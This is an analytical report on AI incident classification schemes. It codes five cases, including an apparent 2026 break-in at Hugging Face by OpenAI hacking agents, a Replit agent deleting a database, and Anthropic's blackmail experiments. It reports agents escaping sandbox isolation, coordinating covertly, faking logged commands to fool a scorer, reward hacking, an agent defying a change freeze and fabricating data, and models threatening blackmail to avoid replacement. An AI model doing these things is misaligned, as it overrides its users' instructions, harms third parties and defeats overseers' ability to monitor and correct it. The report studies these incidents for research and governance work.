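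The threshold is 100 × 9.15 ÷ 14.74, or 62. If the clinic's forty missed treatments cost $200,000, the score is 36. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios, which causes $30 billion in damage, scores 71. Eight scenarios are bounded, four are strict, and none is a deviation.

In principle, the degrees depend on severity and on persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. In practice, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, because the scenarios in the literature seldom discuss persistence. An agent that did $2 billion of damage and that people could then stop in a minute would therefore get the same degree as one that did the same damage but resisted them for a month. METR's tiers include this missing information because they depend on resistance to oversight.

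Stix and colleagues graded outcomes because most scenarios involved several mechanisms, often one setting off another, which they found "largely impossible to consistently and clearly delineate, categorize or estimate". Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the report, names two possible catalysts, misalignment and "pure malfunctions", and Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions might occur even if researchers solved alignment. An official planning for an emergency needs to know how large it could become and whether anyone can contain it, and the answers may be the same for both catalysts.

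This choice makes the classification nearly useless for an incident database. All four clinic cases cost the same and are deviations. Stix and colleagues discuss two real cases that are also deviations. In one, a coding agent wiped a production database although its instructions forbade any changes. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Coders would agree almost perfectly, but their agreement would be worth very little because nearly every event so far would get the same code.

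The degrees could also influence the law. Read literally, the EU code's phrase about the ability to "reliably direct" a model would cover both agents. Stix and colleagues argue against that reading because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, with a significant impact on the EU market. They have a point about the code and about the danger of false alarms, but they acknowledge that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events. A reporting duty that began at bounded loss of control would miss those warnings, and a record of conduct would be the natural place for them.

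### Adding a conduct category to the AI Incident Database

The organisation behind the AI Incident Database decides which new classification schemes to admit, using seven principles set out in its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025). It assesses every proposal against all seven, though several are only preferences. A scheme that classifies conduct using METR's two questions would easily meet some of these principles.

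| Principle | What it asks | Prospects for a conduct scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Categories that fit existing incidents or hazards and do not largely duplicate another scheme | Good, if the proposers explain the difference from MIT subdomain 7.1 |
| Rigour | Expert coders and a documented method, ideally with peer review | Good for METR's method, which has a published rubric |
| Applicability | Definitions clear enough to settle disputes, and a reasonable number of categories | Uncertain until someone measures agreement |
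| Neutrality | Objective description that does not blame the parties | Good, with careful wording |
| Maintenance | Preferably a lasting commitment, and codes for all applicable incidents | The hardest to meet |
| Licensing | Release under the database's Creative Commons licence | A matter of consent |
| Interoperability | Machine-readable format and unique identifiers | Routine |

It is unclear how the first principle applies to METR's collection, because the database may not admit the eighteen incidents that come from evaluations. Either way, the proposers should test their scheme on events already in the database, since its coders will mostly have news reports rather than METR's transcripts.

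Some of METR's wording would have to change. "User" should become a choice among developer, deployer and user, so that coders record whose wishes the system went against. This would also let a researcher compare the results with SB 53, which counts only deception of the developer. "Deception" could become "concealment", which coders can establish more often and which sounds less like an accusation. The categories also need a "not determined" value, or coders will guess when reports lack detail. Four values might be enough for a start: the system stayed within what the people in charge wanted, it went beyond that, it went beyond that and concealed doing so, or the evidence does not show which.

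The proposers would have to do new work to show that coders agree. A convincing trial would take incidents that the editors have tagged as involving AI agents, add some ordinary errors and misuse, and have two people code all of them independently. It should report the coders' overlap on the two rare values separately.

GMF's annotators needed three to five minutes per incident with existing labels. At that rate, two people would need a combined total of roughly 160 to 270 hours to code the 1,600 or so incidents that the database had numbered by July 2026, and far less time if they coded only those with the agent tag. A first pass is therefore feasible, but keeping the coding up to date is harder, as the end of CSET's annotation in 2024 shows. A language model could do the routine coding if people checked a sample of its codes, including every case that it marked as concealment.

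Adding a label such as "Exceeded Authority" through GMF's open tagging would be quicker than proposing a scheme, because the label would need no admission procedure. But it would sit among technical causes of failure, where people researching an agent's conduct towards its users are unlikely to look first.

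## Coding the same five incidents in every scheme

The cause was given in each clinic case, but coders of real events have to work it out from the sources. For the five cases below, the sources range from a tribunal ruling over about $800 to more than a thousand transcripts of AI agents at work.

Some codes are public. The AI Incident Database shows MIT codes, marked as machine-classified, for the Replit, Arup and Air Canada cases, but no CSET codes for any of the four real events. The OECD's monitor has entries for all four, and for an earlier test much like the blackmail experiment. METR's catalogue contains none of the four. The remaining codes are unofficial because they come from applying each scheme's written definitions to the evidence, and the scheme's own coders might decide otherwise.

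### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. For the test, it left out safeguards that its products normally carry, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

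The isolation failed. Agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Some reached the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Using these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software, they got into the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side three days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events left by the attackers.

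The fullest account of the agents' conduct is in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

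Most of the codes depend on these transcripts. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and unethical, and joined anyway, which is good evidence that they acted "knowingly", as METR's definition of overreach puts it. Wijk and colleagues also describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. The evidence for deception is at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. The investigators saw only small tests of this technique, though they could not rule out better-hidden uses.

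The investigators' remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training, but OpenAI's report partly explains it. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a software library found a way to read the hidden original and copied it. The training process rewarded the copy. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident. A coder needs evidence like this to recognise reward hacking, and only the developer could have provided it.

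The investigators did not rerun the incident with changed consequences. They could not query the research model that did most of the work, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The agents' apparent aim is therefore "documented" but not "tested".

### The deletion of a database by Replit's agent

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and test results and delayed the recovery by wrongly claiming that the database could not be restored.

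The published MIT codes are "AI", "Unintentional", "Post-deployment" and 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness). OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) classifies the event as an incident caused by "malfunction and misuse", although its summary describes no misuse by a person. The summary also refers to permanent data loss, which doesn't fit well with a delayed recovery, but this discrepancy affects severity more than cause.

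The codes are based on Lemkin's public posts, which show that the agent was instructed not to make changes and broke that instruction. Without a complete log of what the agent did before the deletion, it is unclear whether it misjudged what a command would do or knew and went ahead because the command helped with some other step. Reporters emphasised the agent's admission that it had run unauthorised commands, but the agent said this in answer to questions after the event, so it is weak evidence of why it ran them.

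The Replit incident would probably qualify for METR's catalogue. It is missing because METR's search found enough detail only in documents by Anthropic and OpenAI, which are the source of all 24 public incidents.

### Blackmail in Anthropic's experiments

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. Its researchers had models from several developers handle email at an invented company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. The executive and the emails were also fictional, so no real person received a threat.

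These experiments are hazards by the reasoning that the OECD's monitor applied to the earlier Claude Opus 4 test. METR's entry rule would exclude them, however clear the transcripts were, because Anthropic designed the experiments to elicit misbehaviour.

The codes for this incident depend more on the design of the test than on the model's conduct. The researchers had the complete transcripts, and they varied the scenario, for example by removing the plan to replace the model. This is better evidence than coders get from a news story. But it is weaker evidence about a deployed system, because a model may have treated the scenario as a role to play, as Summerfield and colleagues argue about tests of this kind.

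### The deepfake fraud at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with people who seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first but then sent $25.6 million (HK$200 million) to the fraudsters in 15 transfers. According to police quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024), everyone else on the call was an impersonation, and the fraudsters had worked from YouTube video and audio of the real people.

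The AI Incident Database's entry for *Incident 634* has the MIT codes "Human", "Intentional", "Post-deployment" and 4.3 (fraud and scams). The entry also lists GMF as an applied scheme but doesn't display the labels. The police account is enough to assign all four MIT codes, because the fraudsters' purpose is obvious from what they did with the money.

The database lists the software as an unknown deepfake app by unknown developers, so nobody can tell whether the developers built it for fraud or the fraudsters used an ordinary product. In Hoffmann's terms, the incident could be either harm by design or misuse.

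The OECD's monitor labels the fraud correctly but gives the wrong reasons. OECD's *AI Deepfake CFO Scam Nets HK$200 Million* (2024) summarises the fraud correctly, but its explanation concerns non-consensual images, extortion and cyberstalking, none of which occurs in the summary. The explanation in OECD's *Deepfake video call leads to $25M fraud* (2024), a later entry on the same case, refers to misinformation and reputational harm, and the theft is missing from both explanations.

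### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. Its answer was wrong, and he overpaid. A Canadian small claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 639*. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by the chatbot, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

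The published MIT codes are "AI", "Unintentional", "Post-deployment" and 3.1 (false or misleading information). OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) classifies the event as an incident and attributes it to "malfunction or erroneous output".

These codes follow from the tribunal's ruling that the chatbot's answer was wrong and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. In a passage that the AI Incident Database reproduces from *The Washington Post*, the tribunal member wrote that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The tribunal could decide who should pay without determining how the chatbot came up with its answer. A GMF annotator would want to know that, because a model that invents a policy and a script with an outdated line call for different labels.

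### The grid

Codes in bold are published. The others are unofficial. The OECD's codes for the blackmail case belong to the earlier Claude Opus 4 test.

| Scheme and field | Hugging Face | Replit | Blackmail test | Arup | Air Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: term | **Incident** | **Incident** | **Hazard** | **Incident** | **Incident** |
| OECD monitor: cause in the explanation | **Malfunction, in some entries with misuse** | **Malfunction and misuse** | **Use and malfunction** | **Use** | **Malfunction or erroneous output** |
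| OECD framework: link to the system | Direct cause | Direct cause | No incident to link | Intentional misuse | Direct cause |
| MIT: entity | AI | **AI** | AI | **Human** | **AI** |
| MIT: intent | Intentional | **Unintentional** | Intentional | **Intentional** | **Unintentional** |
| MIT: timing | Pre-deployment | **Post-deployment** | Pre-deployment | **Post-deployment** | **Post-deployment** |
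| MIT: subdomain | 7.1 | **7.3** | 7.1 | **4.3** | **3.1** |
| CSETv0: intent | Accident | Accident | Unclear | Deliberate or expected | Accident |
| CSETv0: causative factor | Specification, Assurance | Specification | Specification | Unknown | Specification |
| CSETv1: harm | Harm event | Harm event | No clear fit | Harm event | Harm event |
| CSETv1: meant to do the harm? | No | No | No | Yes | No |
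| CSETv1: autonomy | Autonomy1 | Autonomy1 | Autonomy1 | Autonomy3 | Autonomy1 |
| GMF: failure cause | Unsafe Exposure or Access | Unsafe Exposure or Access | New label needed | Misinformation Generation Hazard | Misinformation Generation Hazard |
| METR: overreach | Yes | Yes | Excluded | No | No |
| METR: deception | Yes | Probably | Excluded | No | No |

Most of the unofficial codes have simple explanations. The attack involving OpenAI's agents is an "Accident" in CSETv0 because the company did not plan what the agents did. Arup is "Deliberate or expected" in the same field because the fraudsters controlled the software. The attack is also coded "Assurance" because nobody could monitor the agents adequately. In CSETv1, Arup is a "Yes" because of how the fraudsters deployed the app, regardless of what its makers intended. METR's scales concern agents that go against their users, which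 neither the deepfake app nor the chatbot did.

The GMF row is the least certain because its codings are based on the labels' names. The Arup label is a guess at what an annotator would pick for a system that worked as the fraudsters wanted.

### Which codes set the Hugging Face attack apart

In the OECD's terms, the attack, the fraud and the chatbot's mistake are all AI incidents. The OECD entry of 25 July lists economic or property harm and reputational harm for the attack, and the monitor lists the same harm types for Air Canada. The task types do differ. The attack's entry lists "goal-driven organisation" and "reasoning with knowledge structures/planning", and the entries for the other real cases list neither. But a route planner that worked perfectly until someone stole it could get both values too.

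CSETv0 records the same intent for the attack by the swarm of hacking agents and the chatbot's error about a fare rule, and both can count as "Specification". In CSETv1, the answer to the question about intended harm is "No" for both. A reader who filtered by either field would therefore find the two incidents together. CSETv1's questions about tests would separate them, but would also separate the chatbot's error from a harmless software fault in a laboratory.

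The MIT fields separate the incidents better in combination than one at a time. The attack shares "AI" with the chatbot and "Intentional" with the fraud, and only the pair "AI, Intentional" distinguishes it from both. A coder will enter that pair only if they judge intent by the agents' goal. A coder who judges it by OpenAI's goal will enter "Unintentional", because the company did not expect the break-in, and the attack will then differ from the chatbot only in the timing field.

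Subdomain 7.1 and METR's scales separate the attack from the other two based on the system's conduct. METR's scales also group Replit's agent with OpenAI's, whereas the published MIT code puts Replit's agent in 7.3. The AI Incident Database has not yet published any MIT codes for the attack, and its *Incident 1604* lists no applied scheme, so it is unknown whether the database's automatic coder would choose 7.1.

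### Where two careful coders would differ

A coder could dispute the choice of 7.1 for the attack and argue for 7.6 (multi-agent risks). The decision sequence for subdomains gives 7.6 precedence if no single agent would have caused the harm alone. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even long-running single agents probably could not have, but their examples mostly concern efforts to cheat the benchmark. In the attack, one agent found both the credentials and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and another later gained deeper access. A coder would enter 7.1 if they think the first agent would have done harm by itself, or 7.6 if they look at the whole break-in. The database's older copy of the taxonomy has no 7.6, so coders using it would not face this problem.

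CSETv0's "Accident" code is also open to dispute, because the code changes if even one responsible person expected the behaviour. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the software store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Employees had also warned executives about security months earlier, according to a *New York Times* report in the database's entry. A coder could argue that these people knew what the agents were doing, but another could answer that nobody had predicted an attack on an outside company, and "Accident" seems the better code for that reason.

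For Replit, the dispute is about the fake data. According to the OECD's summary, the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error", which gives it a purpose. The incident database's description mentions the fabrication but no purpose. A coder who relied on the first would score deception on METR's scale and might consider 7.1, while a coder who relied on the second could treat the fake data as one more unreliable output and stay with 7.3. The agent's false claim about restoring the database could also be coded either way, since the agent may have been wrong rather than deceptive.

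How a coder records the timing of the blackmail test depends on which models they have in mind, because Anthropic tested several that were already on sale. A coder who thinks the experiment shows only what models can do under pressure could assign it to subdomain 7.2 (dangerous capabilities).

Coders could disagree even about the chatbot's small error. In the MIT coding, the AI system is the main cause, but the tribunal found the airline negligent, so a coder who started from the ruling could enter "Human". The chatbot's autonomy level is also uncertain. Nobody checked its answers, which suggests Autonomy1, but it only gave information and Moffatt made the purchase himself, which suggests Autonomy3. Some headlines said the chatbot had lied to him, and a coder who took that literally would change the intent code, though nothing in the ruling supports that change.

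Only the Arup fraud gives coders little to argue about, at least in the fields for cause and intent.

### How the codes change with the agents' aim

The reports on the Hugging Face attack give different motives for the agents. OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of attempts to solve the benchmark and says the agents looked for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the agents' answers, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive.

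Their argument rests on the fact that, within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. (OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the flags would have passed.) The agents set out to fool the scorer, and hoped to learn how it worked from data at Hugging Face.

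This comes close to the test Ward and colleagues propose, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent still acts. The agents already had the answers and attacked anyway, so the answers were probably not the main reason. One of the main coordinating agents also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the benchmark's target programs, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. That fits the investigators' reading, though the agent's transcript ended soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. The evidence against this reading is that the search for credentials began when an agent wanted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark.

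Cotra (2026) gives a personal view of a further motive in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that agents often helped their "peers" even when this had no particular benefit for their own tasks, and that some took part in experiments that could ruin their own runs. The second point is weaker than it sounds because agents that had already seen a generated flag expected the scorer to disqualify them, and the agents recruiting volunteers used exactly that argument. The volunteers may therefore have believed they had nothing to lose.

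OpenAI's report gives another explanation, that messages from other agents caused models to deviate from their goal. A reader who commented on Cotra's post suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it.

| Reading of the agents' aim | System's apparent aim in a two-field record | MIT subdomain |
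|---|---|---|
| To solve the benchmark's tasks | An end that people set, pursued by means that nobody wanted | 7.1 if the coder counts the means, otherwise 7.3 |
| To get a pass by fooling the scorer | An end that nobody responsible wanted | 7.1 |
| To help the other agents | An end that nobody responsible wanted | 7.1 or 7.6 |
| To do what other agents asked | An end that other agents set | 7.6, or 7.1 in the older copy |

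The second reading has the best support, and 7.1 is the natural code for it because the subdomain's description includes reward hacking. Under the first reading, the code depends on a rule about means that the MIT definitions do not contain. The choice of reading does not affect the intent field. The agents expected to get into Hugging Face's systems whatever their aim, so the intent code still depends on whether the coder considers the agents' goal or OpenAI's.

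The other codes in the grid would change little. The attack remains an OECD incident, a CSETv0 accident and a CSETv1 "No" under every reading, because those fields do not depend on what the system was pursuing. METR's overreach score also stays the same, because the agents knowingly went beyond their task in each version.

The deception score depends more on the coder's judgment. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they were trying to trick the automated scorer, and the investigators found no case aimed at humans. A strict coder could treat tricking the scorer as part of the overreach and record no deception. But METR's wording covers any step to avoid detection or conceal actions, and the faked commands appeared in the same transcripts that human investigators later read. "Yes" is the better code, with a note that the apparent target was the scorer rather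 than people.

In a new evaluation based on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they had the instructions and software setup of its products. This is useful for prevention, but it doesn't identify the agents' aim, because clearer instructions to stay within bounds could restrain an agent that wanted to solve the task as easily as one that wanted to fool the scorer. Identifying the aim would require telling copies of the agents that the scorer never reads transcripts, then seeing whether they still went to Hugging Face.

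## Checking the codes and counting the cases

Coders who read the same investigation of the Hugging Face attack can still choose different codes, and most incidents in a database have much less detailed sources. How reliable the totals are depends on who assigned the codes and who checked them.

### Who assigns the codes and who checks them

CSET's procedure took the most human work because it followed double coding and peer review with a final quality check of randomly chosen incidents. The MIT repository used a single coder for each risk. A language model assigns the MIT codes in the AI Incident Database, and people have checked only small samples of them.

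CSET's double coding should show how often two people who read the same reports enter different values for intent. Paeth and colleagues give no disagreement rate for this field or any other, though they attribute part of the variation to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. The data needed to calculate a rate may be public. The database has separate pages for Annotator 1 and a further coder (AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*), and anyone can download the complete database. If the download includes each annotator's answers from before the peer review, a researcher could compare them quickly, but corrected answers alone would make the annotators look more consistent than they were. In either case, the rate would measure disagreement about people's intent, not about the system's own aim.

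Researchers could also compare human and machine codes for up to 100 older incidents, because some pages of the AI Incident Database show a CSETv0 intent code, such as "Accident", next to MIT codes labeled "Machine-Classified". They would have to read the mismatches one by one, since the two schemes define intent differently.

### How a language model assigns the MIT codes

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the tool behind the database's MIT codes. He built it as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and it sends two requests per incident to a Claude Sonnet model:

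1. The model summarises the reports, identifies the harms, and assigns the domain, the subdomain and the three causal codes.
2. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of those harms in ten categories.

The tool also stores a short justification for every decision, so a reader can often see why a code is wrong.

Mylius moved the severity rating to a second request, which contains only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. But the model assigns the codes for entity and intent in the first request, where it reads the reports with all their commentary, so a loaded headline could still influence those codes.

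His spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. He gives no such figure for entity or intent, and asks readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative until he has done a further study.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker first displayed the results of Mylius's tool. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the company Arcola AI has since built and now runs the pipeline that produces the tracker's codes. The tracker covers every incident in the AI Incident Database, whereas the database's own *MIT* page had codes for only 988 of roughly 1,600 in July 2026. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that none of the schemes the database hosts covers the whole collection. An incident can have one MIT code in the database and a different one in the tracker, so "the MIT code" is ambiguous unless the source is given.

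These are the database's totals for the 988 incidents.

| Field | First value | Second value | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: 699 | Human: 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 | Intentional: 416 | 12 |
| Timing | Post-deployment: 958 | Pre-deployment: 22 | 8 |

### MIT's comparison with human experts

According to the tracker's pages, its pipeline agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The pages also refer to a forthcoming article. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports such a comparison. It may be the forthcoming article, but it is a pilot for a larger study, so the article may not be out yet.

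Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports on ten incidents and coded them independently, with the same instructions as the model and no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. Eight language models coded the same incidents. On the causal taxonomy, every model matched the consensus more often than the two reviewers had matched each other, by a comfortable margin.

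That result is weaker than it sounds, partly because MIT scored the models on their agreement with the consensus but scored the human reviewers on their agreement with each other. Suppose the two reviewers agreed on 70% of the codes and each had their code chosen for half of the rest. Each reviewer would then match the consensus on 85% of the codes. A model that matched it on 80% would beat the human baseline of 70% but still do worse than either reviewer.

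The causal score also pools entity, intent and timing, which makes 30 codes for ten incidents, and the text gives no separate figure for any of the three. Timing is almost always "Post-deployment", so coders hardly ever disagree about it. The database's totals show how much this matters. Two coders who entered codes at random, in the proportions of the table above, would agree on timing 94% of the time, on entity 58% and on intent 50%. Their pooled agreement would be 67% without either of them having read a single report. MIT used the plain percentage of matching codes for this taxonomy, with no correction for chance. (The ten incidents were not a random sample, so the chance level in the pilot was probably a little different.)

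The pilot provides almost no evidence about separating unwanted goals from lack of capability. Its sample had only two incidents from domain 7, because it took one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. In the database, about 97% of domain 7 incidents are coded 7.3. If those codes are roughly right and MIT picked at random, the chance that at least one of the two incidents was outside 7.3 is about 6%.

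Two expert reviewers also agreed poorly on some of the other scales, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. A model can therefore be as reliable as two experts without being very reliable.

The MIT team acknowledges that its sample is small. It plans to have experts review more incidents, hold some out as a test set, and then reclassify the whole database with a newer model, so the tracker's counts are likely to change. Models also differ in consistency. When they classified the same incident three times, Opus 4.6 repeated its own codes 94% of the time on average and Haiku 4.5 only 69%.

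### Agreement on entity and intent

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 54,000 incidents from English and Chinese news and coded them with the MIT fields. For a benchmark of 2,285 incidents, a language model proposed labels, two experts independently reviewed each incident, and a third settled disagreements. The two experts reached a kappa of 0.74, which is good, but it covers all the fields together. They also probably agreed more often because both started from the model's labels.

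Zhang and colleagues trained models on 80% of the benchmark and tested them on the rest. The next table shows results for the model they then used on the whole collection, along with the chance agreement calculated from the AI Incident Database's totals. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model enters a value wrongly or misses it. Here it seems to be averaged over a field's values, which would give rare values as much weight as common ones.

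| Field | Commonest value in the AI Incident Database | Agreement by chance there | Model's accuracy in RiskNet | Model's F1 in RiskNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI, 71% | 58% | 80% | 0.53 |
| Intent | Unintentional, 57% | 50% | 78% | 0.54 |
| Timing | Post-deployment, 97% | 94% | 94% | 0.34 |

The model entered the wrong entity for about one incident in five, and the wrong intent about as often. A reader who filters for "AI, intentional" needs both codes to be right, which would be the case for about 63% of incidents if the errors were independent.

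Mylius's classifier works from written instructions and was not trained on expert labels, so the closer comparison is with the RiskNet test's models that also lacked this training. They scored 65–69% on entity and 71–75% on intent. His classifier uses Claude rather than Qwen or Kimi, so it could well do better. Training raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy by 16 points on entity but only 7 on intent. This suggests that the experts had conventions for choosing between "AI" and "Human" that the written definition doesn't convey, which fits the trouble that the MIT repository's coders had with phrasing.

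The RiskNet scores for subdomains matter most for rare categories such as 7.1. The same model's F1 was 0.58 when every individual label counted equally but 0.37 when every subdomain counted equally, so its codes were clearly worse for rare subdomains than for common ones.

### Why "AI, intentional" cannot count misaligned systems

The database's page gives totals for each field but not for combinations of fields. Even so, the totals set a minimum for how many incidents have both the entity "AI" and the intent "Intentional". There are 416 intentional incidents. If every incident with the entity "Human" or "Other" were intentional, they would account for 281 + 8 = 289 of these. The rest must be "AI":

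416 − 281 − 8 = 127

The real number is almost certainly higher, because some of the 281 human cases will be mistakes.

The counts on the same page also imply that the own-goals subdomain (7.1) has at most 8 incidents. Domain 7 has 261 incidents and 253 of them are in subdomain 7.3, which leaves 8 for 7.1, 7.2 (dangerous capabilities), 7.4 (lack of transparency) and 7.5 (AI welfare) together. This assumes that the model's domain and subdomain codes are consistent, which they probably are, since one request produces both.

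Even if all eight incidents were in 7.1 and coded "AI, intentional", 119 of the 127 incidents with that pair of codes would be outside 7.1. A researcher who used the codes to count systems with goals of their own would get at least 15 times as many incidents as the database has in 7.1, the subdomain for such systems.

The totals do not show what the other 119 or more incidents are, but most are probably misuse or harmful design, which coders can also file under this pair. A small error rate could produce many of them. If the model entered "AI" for one in twenty of the 283 incidents in Domain 4 (malicious actors), that would add 14 incidents to "AI, intentional", more than the maximum for 7.1.

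Trends in the intent field are also easy to misread. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of intentional incidents in its tracker rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The increase mostly reflects more reported fraud, rather than more misaligned systems. The share attributed to humans also rose every year, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. In an earlier edition of the tracker, malicious actors accounted for 57% of incidents in 2025, compared with 35% over all years.

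### How many incidents are in the own-goals subdomain

The tracker has no headline figure for subdomain 7.1. Readers can filter its charts by subdomain, but MIT's accompanying text only describes the "overwhelming majority" of domain 7 as 7.3. The best published upper limit therefore comes from the database, where at most 8 of 988 incidents (0.8%) fall under 7.1.

Even that limit depends on codes that can change. The AI Incident Database showed 270 incidents in domain 7 in March 2025 but 261 in July 2026, although the other four large domains had all grown. Either someone recoded incidents or the editors merged or removed some. The net fall of nine is larger than the entire remainder that includes the 7.1 incidents, so a routine correction could double the count for 7.1 or reduce it to zero.

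None of the checks on the classifiers reports how many incidents in 7.1 fit its definition. Checking this would take two steps. The quicker but less important one is to read eight or fewer incidents, which would take an hour or two. This would show whether any of them involves a system that steered toward an outcome nobody responsible wanted, or whether the model applied the broad wording to, say, an offensive chatbot.

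The incidents that the model left out of 7.1 are the larger problem. The Replit incident may be one of them, because the agent's fake data could support a code of 7.1 instead of the published 7.3. Some of the 252 other incidents in 7.3 may be similar.

A sample would not settle this. If someone read 50 random incidents from 7.3 and found no misaligned goal pursuit, the true share could still be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level, or about 15 incidents. That is nearly twice the maximum for 7.1. Reading all 253 would be better, and would take one person 13 to 21 hours at the pace of GMF's annotators. The coder would probably enter "not determined" for most of them, because the reports seldom include logs.

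The tracker's per-incident pages might speed up the search. In addition to the codes, the MIT AI Risk Repository lists possible causes that the model identified for each incident. Searching these causes for reward hacking or ignored instructions could turn up cases that are hard to find from the single subdomain code. The listed causes are a model's guesses from news reports, so they would only be leads for a human reader to check.

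### What a low count can show

The low count for 7.1 is good evidence that a language model rarely assigns that code to news reports. We can infer little from it about how often AI systems pursue unwanted goals, partly because the database can contain only what journalists wrote and a small group of volunteers noticed. Paeth and colleagues thank 96 named submitters for more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 source domains.

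Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, that databases built on news over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse harm. For example, journalists are more likely to cover an agent that breaks into another company than one that quietly removes patients from a waiting list, which may go unnoticed unless somebody finds the log.

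In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that existing reporting processes are not sufficient for understanding incidents with agents, and that structured information such as the user's prompts would help establish causes. For 7.1, the prompt is often crucial because it can show whether the aim came from a person.

Another difficulty is that one entry can cover many agents or many similar events. The Hugging Face attack is a single entry, although about 700 agents took part. The database's editors have proposed the term "variant" for an incident that has the same causes and AI system as a known incident, and similar harms. If the clinic vendor sold its agent to a hundred clinics and it deleted patient records at all of them, the database might show one incident with 99 variants, and the count for 7.1 would go up by only one.

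Mengesha and colleagues show how much a trend can depend on whether entries or cases are counted. They used a language model to assess how often conversational AI systems in the United States encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model identified two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 it identified 12, which it estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because some entries summarised whole groups of users. Entries rose sixfold and estimated cases at least five-thousandfold, but neither ratio measures how much more dangerous the systems had become.

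To measure how often a harm occurs, an analyst needs both the number of cases and the exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. Suppose the press reports 20 cases of agents hiding their actions in one year and 40 in the next, while the number of tasks people give to agents grows from one million to four million. The count doubles, but the reported rate falls from 20 to 10 per million tasks. If journalists also became twice as likely to report such a case, the real rate fell to a quarter of its earlier level. Developers know the number of tasks, but hardly any publish it.

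Mengesha and colleagues treat a database's count of easily recognised harms, such as deaths, as a lower bound, since the true number cannot be smaller than the number on record. A count of 7.1 cases becomes a lower bound only after someone has confirmed them, because a 7.1 code may be a mistake.

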